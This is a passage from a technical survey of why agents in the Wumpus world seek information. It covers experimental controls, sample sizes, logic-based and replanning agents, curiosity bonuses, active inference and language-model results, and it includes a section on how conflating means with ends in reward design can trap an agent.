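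Removing death has a similar effect. The goal sweep showed that the detour isn't worthwhile when the hazard at the fork is only a dead end. A gold seeker that skips the detour is then behaving correctly, so we can't learn from its choice whether it would take the detour if the hazard could kill it.

Reusing caves can make an agent seem either less or more interested in information than it is. An agent that has trained in one cave until it knows where the pits are will ignore the sensing square and appear uninterested in information. The example cave from the first section appears in many courses together with its solution, and a program that had memorised the solution would turn back from (2,1) to visit (1,2), as the textbook agent does, without using what it sensed. Fresh caves from the generator avoid both problems.

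The experimenter could avoid all these faults and still conclude too much. If a gold seeker stops taking the detour when its goal changes, that is evidence that it seeks information as a means to finding gold. It is not evidence of instrumental convergence, which would require testing a range of goals with agents that actually pursue them.

### How many caves

A perfectly consistent agent would reveal itself in a few runs. Real agents take the detour in some caves and not in others, so the experimenter has to compare rates. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of caves in which the agent takes the detour under two conditions. The usual approximation for the number of caves needed in each condition is:

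n = 10.507 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 10.507 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and a 90% chance of finding a real difference of the stated size. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used the same two percentages to calculate the smallest effect they could detect with 107 participants. Here is the result for an agent that takes the detour half the time before the change.

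| Detour rate after the change | Caves needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 30% | 121 |
| 40% | 515 |
| 45% | 2,091 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of caves needed. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points between neighbouring rows of the table for the agent with mixed motives would take 515 caves per row, or 2,060 for all four rows. That plan makes three comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Dividing a single 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the requirement to 662 caves per row, or 2,648 in total, and each additional price needs as many again.

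The formula assumes that the caves are independent. Several visits to the sensing square in one cave therefore count once, and so do repeated runs of a program that always makes the same choice in the same cave.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that a motive is absent, especially with few caves. Showing that an agent almost never visits the random square requires a different calculation. An agent that visited it 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding it in all 59 of 59 caves, so 59 caves without a visit support the claim that the true rate is below 5%. To claim a rate below 1%, the experimenter would need 299 caves without a visit.

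All these numbers concern one agent. Two copies of the same program trained on different caves may develop different habits, and testing the first in another thousand caves would reveal nothing about the second. To draw a conclusion about a training method, an experimenter has to train several agents and count each agent, not each cave, as one observation.

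## Agents that plan by logic to find things out

An experimenter needs the controls from the previous section when nobody can see why an agent takes a detour. If somebody wrote the agent's rules by hand, we can also read the rules. Researchers have built several such agents for the Wumpus world. Judging by behavior alone, each might seem to have worked out that it needed information, but the rules show that in some cases the designer had done this for it.

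### An agent that visits every safe square

Thielscher wrote his agent in FLUX, a method for programming agents that know only part of the state of the world. The agent stores what it knows in an open-ended list, which leaves room for facts it hasn't found out yet. Two kinds of constraint limit what those facts could be: NotHolds excludes a fact, and OrHolds requires at least one fact from a set to be true. When the agent feels no breeze, the program adds a NotHolds constraint for a pit in each of the four neighbouring squares. When it feels a breeze, the program adds one OrHolds constraint covering all four. The agent uses no probabilities, and it doesn't know how large the cave is until it bumps into the walls.

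In each square, the agent tries north, east, south and west in that order. It enters the next square only if it hasn't visited it before and can prove that the square contains no pit or living wumpus. When it runs out of directions, it steps back along its path and tries the remaining directions from there. If it finds the gold, it takes the shortest safe path home. If it has tried everything, it ends up back at the start and climbs out. It shoots whenever it knows where the wumpus is and stands in the same row or column.

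Thielscher traces the agent's first moves in a cave with four pits. It goes north to (1,2) and feels a breeze, so (1,3) and (2,2) may contain pits. It returns to the start and goes east to (2,1), where the lack of a breeze shows that (2,2) is safe, then goes north into (2,2). The agent in the first section took the same kind of walk back through the start as an epistemic action, to find out whether (2,2) was safe. Thielscher's agent goes to (2,1) only because east comes after north in its list of directions. It would go there even if it could learn nothing from the square.

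Thielscher ran the agent in 100 random caves at each of six grid sizes. Each square had a pit with probability 0.2, and the wumpus and the gold were in squares without pits. He subtracted a point for every action, including turns. The fourth column shows the average points the agent lost through its actions and arrows.

| Grid size | Caves where it found the gold | Total score | Points lost per cave | Seconds per action |
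|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 45 | 43,028 | 20 | 0.028 |
| Second | 35 | 32,596 | 24 | 0.029 |
| Third | 23 | 20,276 | 27 | 0.034 |
| Fourth | 18 | 15,471 | 25 | 0.046 |
| Fifth | 15 | 12,616 | 24 | 0.050 |
| Largest | 13 | 10,012 | 30 | 0.058 |

The agent never died, and it still needed less than a second per action in a much larger grid with fewer pits and the gold in the far corner. Exploring lowered its score by only 20 to 30 points per cave, so the totals fell almost entirely because of gold it didn't find.

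Much of that is due to its caution. If the agent feels a breeze in the start square, it can't prove either neighbour safe, so it leaves at once. That happens in 36% of these caves, whatever their size. It also leaves at once if it smells the wumpus there. In that case, Chiarandini's trick of shooting straight ahead would let it continue, but this agent shoots only at a wumpus it has located. Thielscher suggests it might score more if it occasionally stepped into a square it couldn't prove safe.

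The program never compares the benefit of a reading with the moves needed to get it. If an experimenter changed the scores, the agent would act the same, even if the gold were worth nothing or entering the sensing square at the fork lost it 2000 points. It would also act the same if told that no later task would follow. Its exploration would look like a habit under the four controls. It goes straight home once it has the gold, which an agent with a large information bonus would not do, but that is also a fixed instruction. Thielscher reasoned from the goal to the need for exploration when he wrote the strategy, and the agent carries out the result.

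### Plans chosen for the knowledge they bring

Sławomir Nowaczyk and Jacek Malec at Lund University developed an agent that could reason about what it would learn from a plan before carrying it out. *Deduction and Exploratory Assessment of Partial Plans* (2005) presents the initial idea. Finding a complete plan is often too hard, so the agent carries out incomplete plans that look promising and uses what it learns to plan further ahead.

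The game in Nowaczyk's *Learning and Planning of Situated Resource Bounded Agents* (2006) is simpler than the standard one. It has no pits or gold, and the agent wins by shooting an arrow at the wumpus's square. Shooting is easy once the agent knows where to aim, so Nowaczyk says the main goal can be reduced to learning the wumpus's position.

The agent's language includes a few special predicates. Holds(s, f) means that statement f is true in situation s. Informs(a, f) means that action a reveals whether f is true. Knows(s, p, f) means that the agent knows f will be true after it carries out plan p in situation s. Nowaczyk (2007), in *Knowledge Representation for Learning How to Evaluate Partial Plans*, uses the last of these to show what makes a plan informative. With the squares numbered as before, his example is:

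Knows(s, ∅, Wumpus(2,3) ∨ Wumpus(3,2))

Knows(s, p, Wumpus(2,3)) ∨ Knows(s, p, Wumpus(3,2))

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty plan, so the first line means the agent already knows the wumpus is in one of the two squares. The second line means the agent will know which square after carrying out plan p. An agent that can prove both lines has a reason to carry out p, even though it can't yet tell what it will find.

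Suppose the agent in a three-by-three cave smelled nothing in (1,1) or (1,2) and is now in (2,2), where it smells the wumpus. The wumpus must be in (2,3) or (3,2), as in the first line. The agent can go back to (1,2) and on to (1,3), which is next to (2,3) but not (3,2). Both moves are safe, and afterwards the agent will know where to shoot. So this walk is a plan p that makes the second line true.

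In the experiments, the agent considered only plans of one or two moves. A complete plan for the three-by-three cave has 13 steps if it covers every possible position of the wumpus, and the number grows quickly with the size of the cave. The short plans can branch. For example, the agent might go to (1,2), then return to the start if it smells the wumpus and continue to (2,2) if it doesn't.

Nowaczyk's doctoral thesis, *Conditional Partial Plans for Rational Situated Agents* (2008), gives another reason to seek information, which applies only to agents with limited computing power. His agent uses Active Logic, which labels each conclusion with the step at which the agent reached it, so the agent can account for the time it spends thinking. An observation rules out situations that the agent would otherwise have to consider when planning, so it could be useful even if the agent would have made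 the same moves without it. The calculations in the earlier sections ignore the computation that thinking requires, so they would give such an observation a value of zero.

### What the Lund agent learned

The published experiments from 2007 tested the narrower question of whether the agent could learn to recognise "bad" plans, those that might get it killed. Nowaczyk used PROGOL, a program that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The examples came from three games in the three-by-three cave, and the player considered 134 plans in each game.

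PROGOL's results depended on which facts it received. When it received nearly everything the agent knew and no guidance, it produced rules too inaccurate to be useful. The rules improved greatly when Nowaczyk specified which predicates mattered. Facts about smells alone were not enough, but with facts about where the wumpus might be, PROGOL found the correct rules from 30 random examples, or from five that Nowaczyk chose by hand.

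According to these rules, a plan is bad if it passes through or ends in a square that might contain the wumpus, or if it would end in one should the agent smell something on the way. If the agent smells nothing, all the neighbouring squares are safe, so the rules don't need to cover where it goes.

*An Architecture for Resource Bounded Agents* (Nowaczyk and Malec, 2007) compared what the agent observes with what it infers, both in the cave and in a modified chess ending. PROGOL learned to identify bad plans correctly only when its examples included conclusions that the agent's reasoning module had drawn from the observations. Learning also made the reasoning faster. In Nowaczyk's tests, analysing a complete game took about 15 hours, but about six when the agent could discard bad plans early.

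But the learned rules don't identify which safe plans are informative. In one of the three training games, the player smelled the wumpus from (2,2), stepped into (2,3), survived, and concluded that the wumpus was in (3,2). As described above, a safe two-move walk to (1,3) would have given the same answer. If the wumpus was equally likely to be in either square, the player took an unnecessary 50% risk of death. The rules would reject the step into (2,3), but they give no reason to prefer the walk to (1,3) over any other safe plan.

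The designers gave the agents their preference for informative plans. Nowaczyk's 2006 paper describes agents that choose the plans that will give them the most knowledge, and his remark about the goal explains why this is sensible in a game where nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the wumpus. The agent did not work this out for itself. In the thesis, Nowaczyk notes that the rules never divide the game into finding the wumpus and then killing it. He says the agent will have to discover this division on its own, which he calls a difficult problem.

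An experimenter could test whether an agent had made that discovery by changing the goal to reaching a square along a route already known to be safe. An agent that sought the wumpus's position only to shoot it should then stop looking, while one that always chose the most informative plan would continue. The test would need the version with the arrow, because the 2007 architecture paper and the thesis describe a basic game in which finding out where the wumpus is is the final goal.

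Nowaczyk also gives the agent what he calls a dual aim, which is to win the current game and to gather as much general knowledge as possible for later ones. Such knowledge includes rules for recognising bad plans but not the wumpus's position, which may change from game to game. The previous section called this motive for gathering knowledge expected later goals. The Lund agent rarely has to sacrifice anything for it, because it learns after each game, when the wumpus's position is no longer secret, and so needs no extra moves.

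The two aims conflict only if the agent has to experiment during the game. Nowaczyk notes that an agent training in a simulator can try dangerous plans because its mistakes have no lasting effects, while a physical robot must be much more careful. A researcher could test whether the second aim affects the agent's choices by offering it an experiment that lowers its chance of winning the current game but teaches it a general rule. If the agent runs the experiment when more games will follow but not in the last game, it is gathering knowledge for later.

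### Taking readings because a move requires proof

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, by Ronen Brafman and Guy Shani, presents SDR, a planner that in its basic form has no preference for informative plans. Their cave, described earlier, has four possible layouts, with one wumpus in (2,3) or (3,2) and another in (3,4) or (4,3). The agent has to get from (1,1) to (4,4), and smelling is a separate action. The agent may enter a square only if it knows that the square has no wumpus, so it cannot die.

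SDR stands for "Sample, Determinize, Replan". The planner picks one possible layout as a guess and assumes that every reading will come out as it would in that layout. The agent must know that a square is safe before entering it, and a guess can't establish that, so the plan must include readings that would prove each uncertain square on the route safe if the guess were right. When an actual reading contradicts the guess, SDR discards the layouts that don't fit the reading, picks one of those that remain and plans again.

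The agent has to take its readings in the right order. It can reach (4,4) only through (3,4) or (4,3), one of which contains a wumpus, so the end of the journey resembles the fork from the earlier sections. A smell in (2,4) could come from either (3,4) or (2,3), so the agent has to locate the first wumpus before it can interpret a reading there. It can do this in (1,3). If it smells nothing, the first wumpus is in (3,2), and the agent can go through (2,3) to take its next reading in (2,4). If it smells something, the first wumpus is in (2,3), and the agent can go to (4,2) instead. Depending on the layout, the journey takes between six and ten moves, with an average of eight if all four layouts are equally likely. An agent with a map would need six.

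In this version, SDR seeks information in order to reach its goal. It takes readings because it has to enter certain squares to reach (4,4), and the rules require proof that those squares are safe.

Brafman and Shani also built two variants that seek information by design. SDR-Obs takes every reading that could reveal something unknown without changing anything in the cave. SDR-SR has the extra goal of proving that the guessed layout is the real one. The table shows average results over 25 runs in larger caves, where wumpuses and pits lie along the diagonal.

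| Grid | Basic SDR | SDR-Obs | SDR-SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 27 actions, 10 seconds | 35 actions, 7 seconds | 26 actions, 9 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 45 actions, 102 seconds | 71 actions, 66 seconds | 40 actions, 54 seconds |
| 15 × 15 | 61 actions, 465 seconds | 120 actions, 324 seconds | 72 actions, 369 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 80 actions, 1,296 seconds | 173 actions, 773 seconds | 112 actions, 953 seconds |

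In the largest cave, SDR-Obs took more than twice as many actions as basic SDR but finished in 40% less time. The extra readings ruled out layouts early and made planning easier, which is the benefit Nowaczyk expected for agents with limited computing power. An experimenter who counted only actions would conclude that the extra readings were useless. We need to know whether planning time matters for an agent before we judge its readings that way.

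The three planners should behave differently in the four-layout cave if the agent only has to reach (1,4). It could walk up the first column, which never contains a wumpus, so basic SDR would have no reason to take any readings. SDR-Obs would still smell for a wumpus along the way, and SDR-SR would go farther than necessary to find out where the second wumpus was.

Brafman and Shani didn't run that test, but they did remove the rule that a square must be safe before the agent can enter it. The agent could then walk into a hazard and die, as in the standard cave. Basic SDR and both variants failed on all three grid sizes tested. The basic planner only had to find a route that was safe in the layout it had guessed, so it didn't check for hazards. In the four-layout cave, an agent that takes no readings has at most an even chance of reaching (4,4) alive.

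SDR-Obs failed even with its built-in readings, because several layouts may still be possible after a reading and the planner then acts as if one of them were real. CLG, an earlier planner that Brafman and Shani used for comparison, solved the same caves. It keeps track of every possible layout, so it could detect plans that would kill the agent in some of them. Of the planners in this section, CLG is the clearest example of one that seeks information because its goal requires it, since no rule forced it to prove a square safe before entering.

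In another variation, a hazard only sends the agent back to the start, so whether to check a square depends on how far the agent has come. Suppose the agent has to choose between two squares, exactly one of which has a hazard, each is equally likely to be the hazardous one, and checking takes four extra moves. A wrong guess wastes one move and the walk back from the start, so checking is worthwhile only when the agent is more than seven moves away. CLG couldn't solve these caves within the time limit. Basic SDR could, but it always stepped into the doubtful square without comparing the two options. This variation could serve as a further control, because an agent that takes readings only when they help with its goal should skip the check near the start and make it farther away.

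## Agents whose objective includes learning

The SDR-Obs planner takes every useful reading because its designers gave it that rule. Designers can also give an agent a bonus for gaining information and let it decide which readings to take. In 2026, an agent with such a bonus beat four rival methods in a version of the Wumpus world. Whether it needed the bonus depends on how the rivals planned.

### Measuring what a reading teaches

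The usual bonus is proportional to expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects a reading to reduce its uncertainty. If b(s) is the agent's probability for layout s, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) × log₂ b(s)

The expected information gain of a reading is then:

H(b) − Σ Pr(o) × H(b′)

As before, o is a possible result and b′ is the agent's belief after updating on o. An agent that receives a bonus of w points per bit of information chooses the plan that maximizes expected score plus w times expected information gain.

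At the pit fork, a reliable reading provides one bit. An agent that only wants to leave the cave would therefore make the four-move detour if its bonus were more than four points per bit. The next table compares the bits in several readings with their value to a gold seeker. The surprise column shows the percept's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the percept is.

| Reading in the sensing square | Surprise, in bits | Information gain, in bits | Value to a gold seeker, in points |
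|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, pit equally likely in A or B | 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| Wrong 15% of the time, pit equally likely in A or B | 1 | 0.39 | 700 |
| Always right, pit in A with probability 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 200 |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reading in the third row provides more bits than the one in the second but is worth 500 points less. If an agent could take only one of the two, a large enough bonus for information would make it choose the third-row reading anyway.

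### Agents that only want to learn

Some theorists have removed the score altogether. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He noted that, unlike AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, it needs no teacher to hand out rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent also never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows.

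The first knowledge-seeking agents maximised surprise. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts them, as in the noisy TV problem. Suppose such an agent stands in the sensing square at the fork with the sensor that is wrong 15% of the time. Each new reading has at least 0.61 bits of surprise on average, however many the agent has taken, so it could stay there forever. Yet all the readings together can't give it more than one bit of information about the pit.

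In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain. They showed that the resulting agent doesn't mistake noise for information. They also say it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An agent in the cave needs that ability because it has to learn what would happen in a pit without entering one.

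In the standard cave, the two kinds of agent would behave identically. The layout fixes every percept, so only something an agent didn't know about the layout can surprise it. An experimenter would need the random-percept control to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent avoids traps it can't escape. This is an example of an instrumental goal. A knowledge seeker loses no points by dying, but a dead agent learns nothing more, so it has a reason to stay out of pits.

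An agent whose objective rewards learning but doesn't penalize death loses its reason to avoid danger once it has nothing left to learn in safety. Suppose it has felt breezes in (1,2) and (2,1), smelled nothing and already fired its arrow. It has visited every square it can prove safe, so it will learn nothing by staying put or going home. It could still learn something by stepping into (1,3), so it would accept the 31% risk of a pit there. An agent that wanted to leave would go home instead, so the two would behave alike only while safe squares remained to explore.

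According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, both kinds of agent are "strongly asymptotically optimal" in deterministic computable worlds, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as any agent could from their current position. This guarantee doesn't rule out falling into a pit. An agent at the bottom of one still meets the standard, because no agent could learn anything from there.

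### Expected free energy

Active inference puts the goal and the bonus into one quantity, expected free energy, which the agent tries to minimise. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, by Wouter Nuijten, Mykola Lukashchuk and colleagues, divides it into several terms. When the results of moves are certain, it comes down to this for each step, apart from a constant:

−expected reward + ambiguity − novelty

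Ambiguity = H(o | x, θ)

Novelty = H(o | x) − H(o | x, θ)

Here o is the percept, x is the agent's state (including its position), and θ is the layout of the cave. Ambiguity is the unpredictability that would remain in the percept if the agent knew the layout. Novelty is the unpredictability that knowing the layout would remove, so it equals the expected information gain about the layout. For the readings in the table above, novelty is the third column and ambiguity is the second column minus the third.

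Because of the ambiguity term, the agent may avoid a useful reading. The faulty sensor at the fork, which is wrong 15% of the time, has 0.61 bits of ambiguity and 0.39 bits of novelty, so together these two terms count against using it. They balance at an error rate of about 11%. A gold seeker would give up to 700 points for a reading from this sensor, while an active inference agent would find the reading slightly unattractive, apart from any reward it expected to follow.

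The scale of the scores also matters in active inference. It expresses a goal as a probability distribution over states, in which a state with reward R has a weight proportional to exp(R). One unit of reward then offsets one natural unit of information, which is 1.44 bits. If we used the standard scoring directly, one bit would be worth 0.69 points, and an agent that wanted to leave would skip the four-move detour at the fork. If we first divided all the scores by 1000, one bit would be worth 693 of the original points, and the same agent would make the detour. Rescaling the scores makes no difference to an agent that only maximises its expected score, but it determines how curious an active inference agent is.

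### A cave with a scanner

Nuijten and colleagues tested agents in the simplified cave described in the first section, where the agent only has to reach the gold. The grid was apparently five by five, the size they use as an example. They generated 25 layouts and gave the agent all of them as possibilities, with equal starting probabilities. A run ended if the agent entered a square with a pit or the wumpus.

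The agent's readings of breeze, stench, glitter and its own position are noisy, and one move in a hundred goes in the wrong direction. The agent can use a step to take the SCAN action, which reduces the error rate for breeze, stench and glitter to 0.1% for that step only. It begins with 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the layout, and the three signals can supply at most three bits, so one scan can't fully identify the layout. The agent has 16 steps in all, and it plans eight steps ahead and replans after each step.

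The experiment compared five planning methods:

- Belief propagation asks which actions would be likely if the agent reached its goal. It tends to assume good luck.
- Reward-only planning corrects this optimism and maximises expected reward.
- Risk-minimising planning adds a term that favours moves with less predictable results.
- An earlier heuristic from the same research group responds to ambiguity but leaves out novelty.
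- The full method includes both ambiguity and novelty.

Each method played 1000 episodes in the cave and in two other small worlds, Frozen Lake and RockSample.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus world, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward-only planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
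| Earlier heuristic | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full method | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In the cave, the 95% confidence interval for the full method runs from 37.7% to 43.7%. For risk-minimising planning, the best of the other methods, it runs from 21.4% to 26.6%.

The other two worlds help explain why the earlier heuristic did so badly in the cave. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four sheet of ice with two hidden holes. A scan also makes every later reading almost perfect, so it keeps reducing ambiguity for the rest of the run. The heuristic responds to this lasting reduction and does as well as the full method.

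In RockSample, the agent can check whether any of three rocks is good or bad, collect rocks, and leave. A check produces one noisy reading and has no effect on later ones, so it doesn't reduce ambiguity at future steps, and only the novelty term favours checking. The full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks, while agents using the other four methods walked straight to the exit in three steps. A scan in the cave also affects only one reading, and Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the heuristic failed there for the same reason.

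In one of two episodes shown in detail, the gold was in the corner opposite the start. Agents using belief propagation and reward-only planning never scanned and stayed near the start until time ran out. The agent with the earlier heuristic scanned once and then walked into the pit next to the start. The risk-minimising agent wandered for 15 steps and fell into a pit. The agent using the full method alternated scans with moves and reached the gold in ten steps.

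In the other episode, the risk-minimising agent scanned once, although its objective does not reward the information a scan provides. A scan alone therefore does not show that an agent is curious.

In the cave, moving from reward-only planning to risk-minimising planning raised success by 18.5 percentage points without adding any term about percepts. The ambiguity and novelty terms together added the remaining 16.7 points. No version of the full method included one without the other, so the evidence that novelty in particular was responsible comes mainly from RockSample.

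The 24.0% may also understate what risk-minimising planning can do. Its calculations are supposed to settle on a stable answer, but in a separate test in the cave they did so for at most two of the five random seeds. The confidence intervals cover chance variation across the 1000 episodes, which used only 25 layouts, so they don't measure how the methods would compare on new layouts.

### Why the reward-only planner ignores the scanner

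Two features of how the reward-only planner plans kept it from assigning any value to a scan, so its behavior doesn't show that an agent needs a bonus to seek information well in the cave.

First, the planner updates its belief about the layout when a real reading arrives, but holds that belief fixed while planning, even when the plan includes a scan. Second, its planned moves can depend on its state but not on what it has sensed, so the plan continues in the same way whatever a scan reveals. For this planner, as for the earlier one that ignores its future observations, a scan is a wasted step.

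RockSample shows how much difference this makes, because we can calculate the best possible result. A good rock is worth 2 points, a bad one loses 3, and the exit is worth 1. Each rock is equally likely to be good or bad, so collecting an unchecked rock lowers the score by an average of 0.5 points (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5). But a check made while standing on a rock is always right, so an agent that checks first and collects only good rocks gains an average of 1 point per rock (0.5 × 2). Steps don't lower the score, so with three rocks and the exit, the best possible average is 4 points.

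An agent that knew from the start which rocks were good would also average 4 points, so no agent can expect more. A standard POMDP planner, which accounts for future observations, would find this strategy by maximising reward alone. Nuijten and colleagues write that without the novelty term, a check has no value and leaving is optimal. Their claim holds for planners that can't react to the check's result, but not for reward maximisation in general.

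The full method averaged 4.01 points, matching the ideal within the margin of error, so the bonus worked very well as a substitute. The full method has the same two limitations as the reward-only planner, and it also can't predict that a reading will change its later moves. It scans because the objective rewards scanning. Once the real reading arrives, it updates its belief and makes a better plan.

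The substitute can count the same information more than once. The belief stays fixed during planning, so the novelty of each future step is measured from the same starting point and added up. At the fork, a plan to take the same reliable reading twice would score two bits, although there is only one bit to learn. Replanning after every step limits this error, because once the agent has actually taken the first reading, the second has no novelty left.

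Nuijten and colleagues did not compare their method with a standard POMDP solver or report the best achievable success rate in the cave, so we can't tell whether 40.7% is close to the limit or far below it. In some layouts the hazards might even block the way to the gold. The 25 layouts and about 25 squares give only some 625 combinations, so a good approximate solver should be able to handle the problem.

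A solver would also allow a direct test of why agents seek information. If agents no longer had any reason to reach the gold, one that maximised reward through a POMDP should stop scanning, while one using the full method should continue until it had little left to learn about the layout. The 2026 experiment can't show this difference because every agent in it had the goal of reaching the gold.

### Where curiosity helps and where it misleads

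A bonus may also be useful when an agent doesn't know its future tasks. In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) studied agents that had to learn how their actions moved them around unfamiliar worlds. One type of world was a maze of 36 rooms with unreliable moves and 30 hidden portals that sent the agent back to a base. The agents chose actions for the information they expected to gain about the results of their moves.

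Little and Sommer's agents learned faster than agents using earlier exploration methods, which made them better at navigating and gathering rewards. A bonus for learning thus prepared them for goals they didn't yet have. Little and Sommer also found that agents whose bodies limit what they can observe must coordinate several actions to learn efficiently. An agent that always takes the most informative next step can miss these combinations, just as the short-sighted gold seeker rejected two readings because neither was useful alone.

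None of this involved a fatal mistake. For one type of world, Little and Sommer kept only examples in which the agent could get from any state to any other, which rules out anything like a pit.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) did include danger in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Their grid has lava, which kills the agent, and ice, where it slips at random. They compared three rewards, each without any outside goal: one for information gain, one for visiting rarely seen states, and one for empowerment, which measures how much control the agent has over what happens next.

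Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it recognised that it had no control there. A second agent, which learned its own model of the world from images, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

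This is consistent with the proof by Orseau and colleagues that an ideal knowledge seeker avoids inescapable traps, because the lava wasn't inescapable. After death ended an episode, the agent could start another and go on learning, so it lost little apart from time. Designers shouldn't expect a curious agent trained in a cave that restarts after each death to have learned the caution it would need in a cave where death is final.

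### When a means becomes an end

A bonus for learning treats something useful as if it were valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight substitution of this kind can be very harmful. Their paper concerns rewards attached to states of the world and doesn't discuss information bonuses, so applying its result to the cave requires a further inference.

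Let r be the true reward for each state and V the state's value, which includes the rewards that the agent can expect to follow. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from scaling and a constant, it has this form:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The number β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures the degree of conflation. A state that merely leads to something good has a high value, so r̂ assigns it a reward of its own.

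The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward. From there it can eventually reach an intermediate state, where it loses one point per step. It can choose to stay in the intermediate state or go on to a final state worth a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state in each cycle. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a full cycle appears to earn 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and, by the true measure, loses a point at every step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above about 1 would have the same effect, even though the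 true prize is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets this worst result if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They identify two features that make a world dangerous in this way. The agent can't often visit the states with high rewards, and it can often visit states with high value but poor rewards. They prove the result only for their three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

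Designers have a good reason to make this mistake, since rewarding the steps towards a goal can help an agent learn faster. They often add an information bonus for that purpose. The mistake can also arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream and can't tell whether she likes vegetables or only wants to be healthy. A program that watched an expert in the cave walk back to check for a breeze could likewise conclude that the expert valued checking for its own sake.

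A fixed cave, though, lacks the second dangerous feature, because information runs out. Once the agent knows where a pit is, it learns nothing by checking again, which limits the harm a bonus can do. Suppose an agent plans perfectly and receives 20 points per bit for learning about the pits. With a 0.2 chance of a pit in each of 15 squares, there are about 10.8 bits to learn, so its total bonus can't exceed 217 points. It would therefore never accept a plan whose expected score was more than 217 points below the best available. That loss could be serious, but it is limited, unlike the loss in the three-state example.

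The limit disappears if there is always something new to learn. Suppose the gold reappears each time the agent takes it out, a round trip takes 100 moves, and the pit at the fork jumps at random between A and B after every step. Collecting the gold earns an average of 9 points per step. A reading in the sensing square now provides one bit at every step, the pit's new location, so an agent with the same bonus can earn 20 points per step by standing still there and would never collect the gold.

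## Language models in the cave and in similar worlds

The curious agents in the previous section collect information because their designers wrote a bonus for it into the objective. A language model, a program trained to predict text and then usually to follow instructions, has no explicit bonus of this kind that we can inspect. If it ignores the sensing square at the fork and guesses, there are at least three possible reasons. It may fail to infer that a breeze there would mean a pit in A. It may infer this but fail to value the reading. Or it may lack an incentive, because the detour would lower its expected score.

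We can calculate whether the model has an incentive to take the detour, as in the earlier sections. To distinguish faulty inference from undervaluing information, an experimenter could tell the model that the pit is equally likely to be in A or B, and what each percept would mean. If the model now takes the detour, its problem was inference. If it still guesses, it doesn't value the reading enough.

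### A text version of the cave

*LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned the Wumpus world into a text game and had five language models play it 150 times each. Half the runs used three-by-three caves and half four-by-four, with at most one wumpus and three pits. The start square and its two neighbours were always safe. Before each move, the model received a list of everything the agent had sensed so far and the number of pits and wumpuses, so it didn't have to rely on its memory.

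| Model | Found the gold | Killed the wumpus | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 3.3% | 54.3 |
| o1-mini | 65.3% | 19.3% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 27.3% | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 78.0% | 28.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 28.7% | 81.3 |

All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these scores are from an earlier generation. The differences in success between the last three could easily be due to chance.

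The scoring differs from the standard rules. Each run starts with 50 points. The gold adds 50, each step subtracts one, a pit subtracts 20 and the wumpus subtracts 30. Killing the wumpus adds 20 points, so killing it is partly a final goal, as in Temple University's version of the cave. The run ends when the agent takes the gold, so knowing the way back has no value.

Dying also loses only 20 points, compared with the 50 gained for the gold. At the pit fork, an agent that guesses can expect to gain 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, and one that knows where the pit is gains 50. The reading is therefore worth 35 points, or 70% of the prize, compared with 100% under the standard rules. An agent one step from certain gold should accept up to a 71% risk of falling into a pit, compared with 50% under the standard rules.

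Li and colleagues describe the models' errors only in general terms, but their averages imply that most failed runs ended in death. GPT-4o-mini took 4.49 steps per run, found the gold 66 times and killed the wumpus five times. Without any deaths, it would have averaged 68.2 points. It actually averaged 54.3, and a death lowers a run's score by at most 30 points, so at least 70 of its 84 failures must have been deaths. For o1-mini, the same calculation gives at least 48 deaths in 52 failures. These models rarely chose to leave with nothing.

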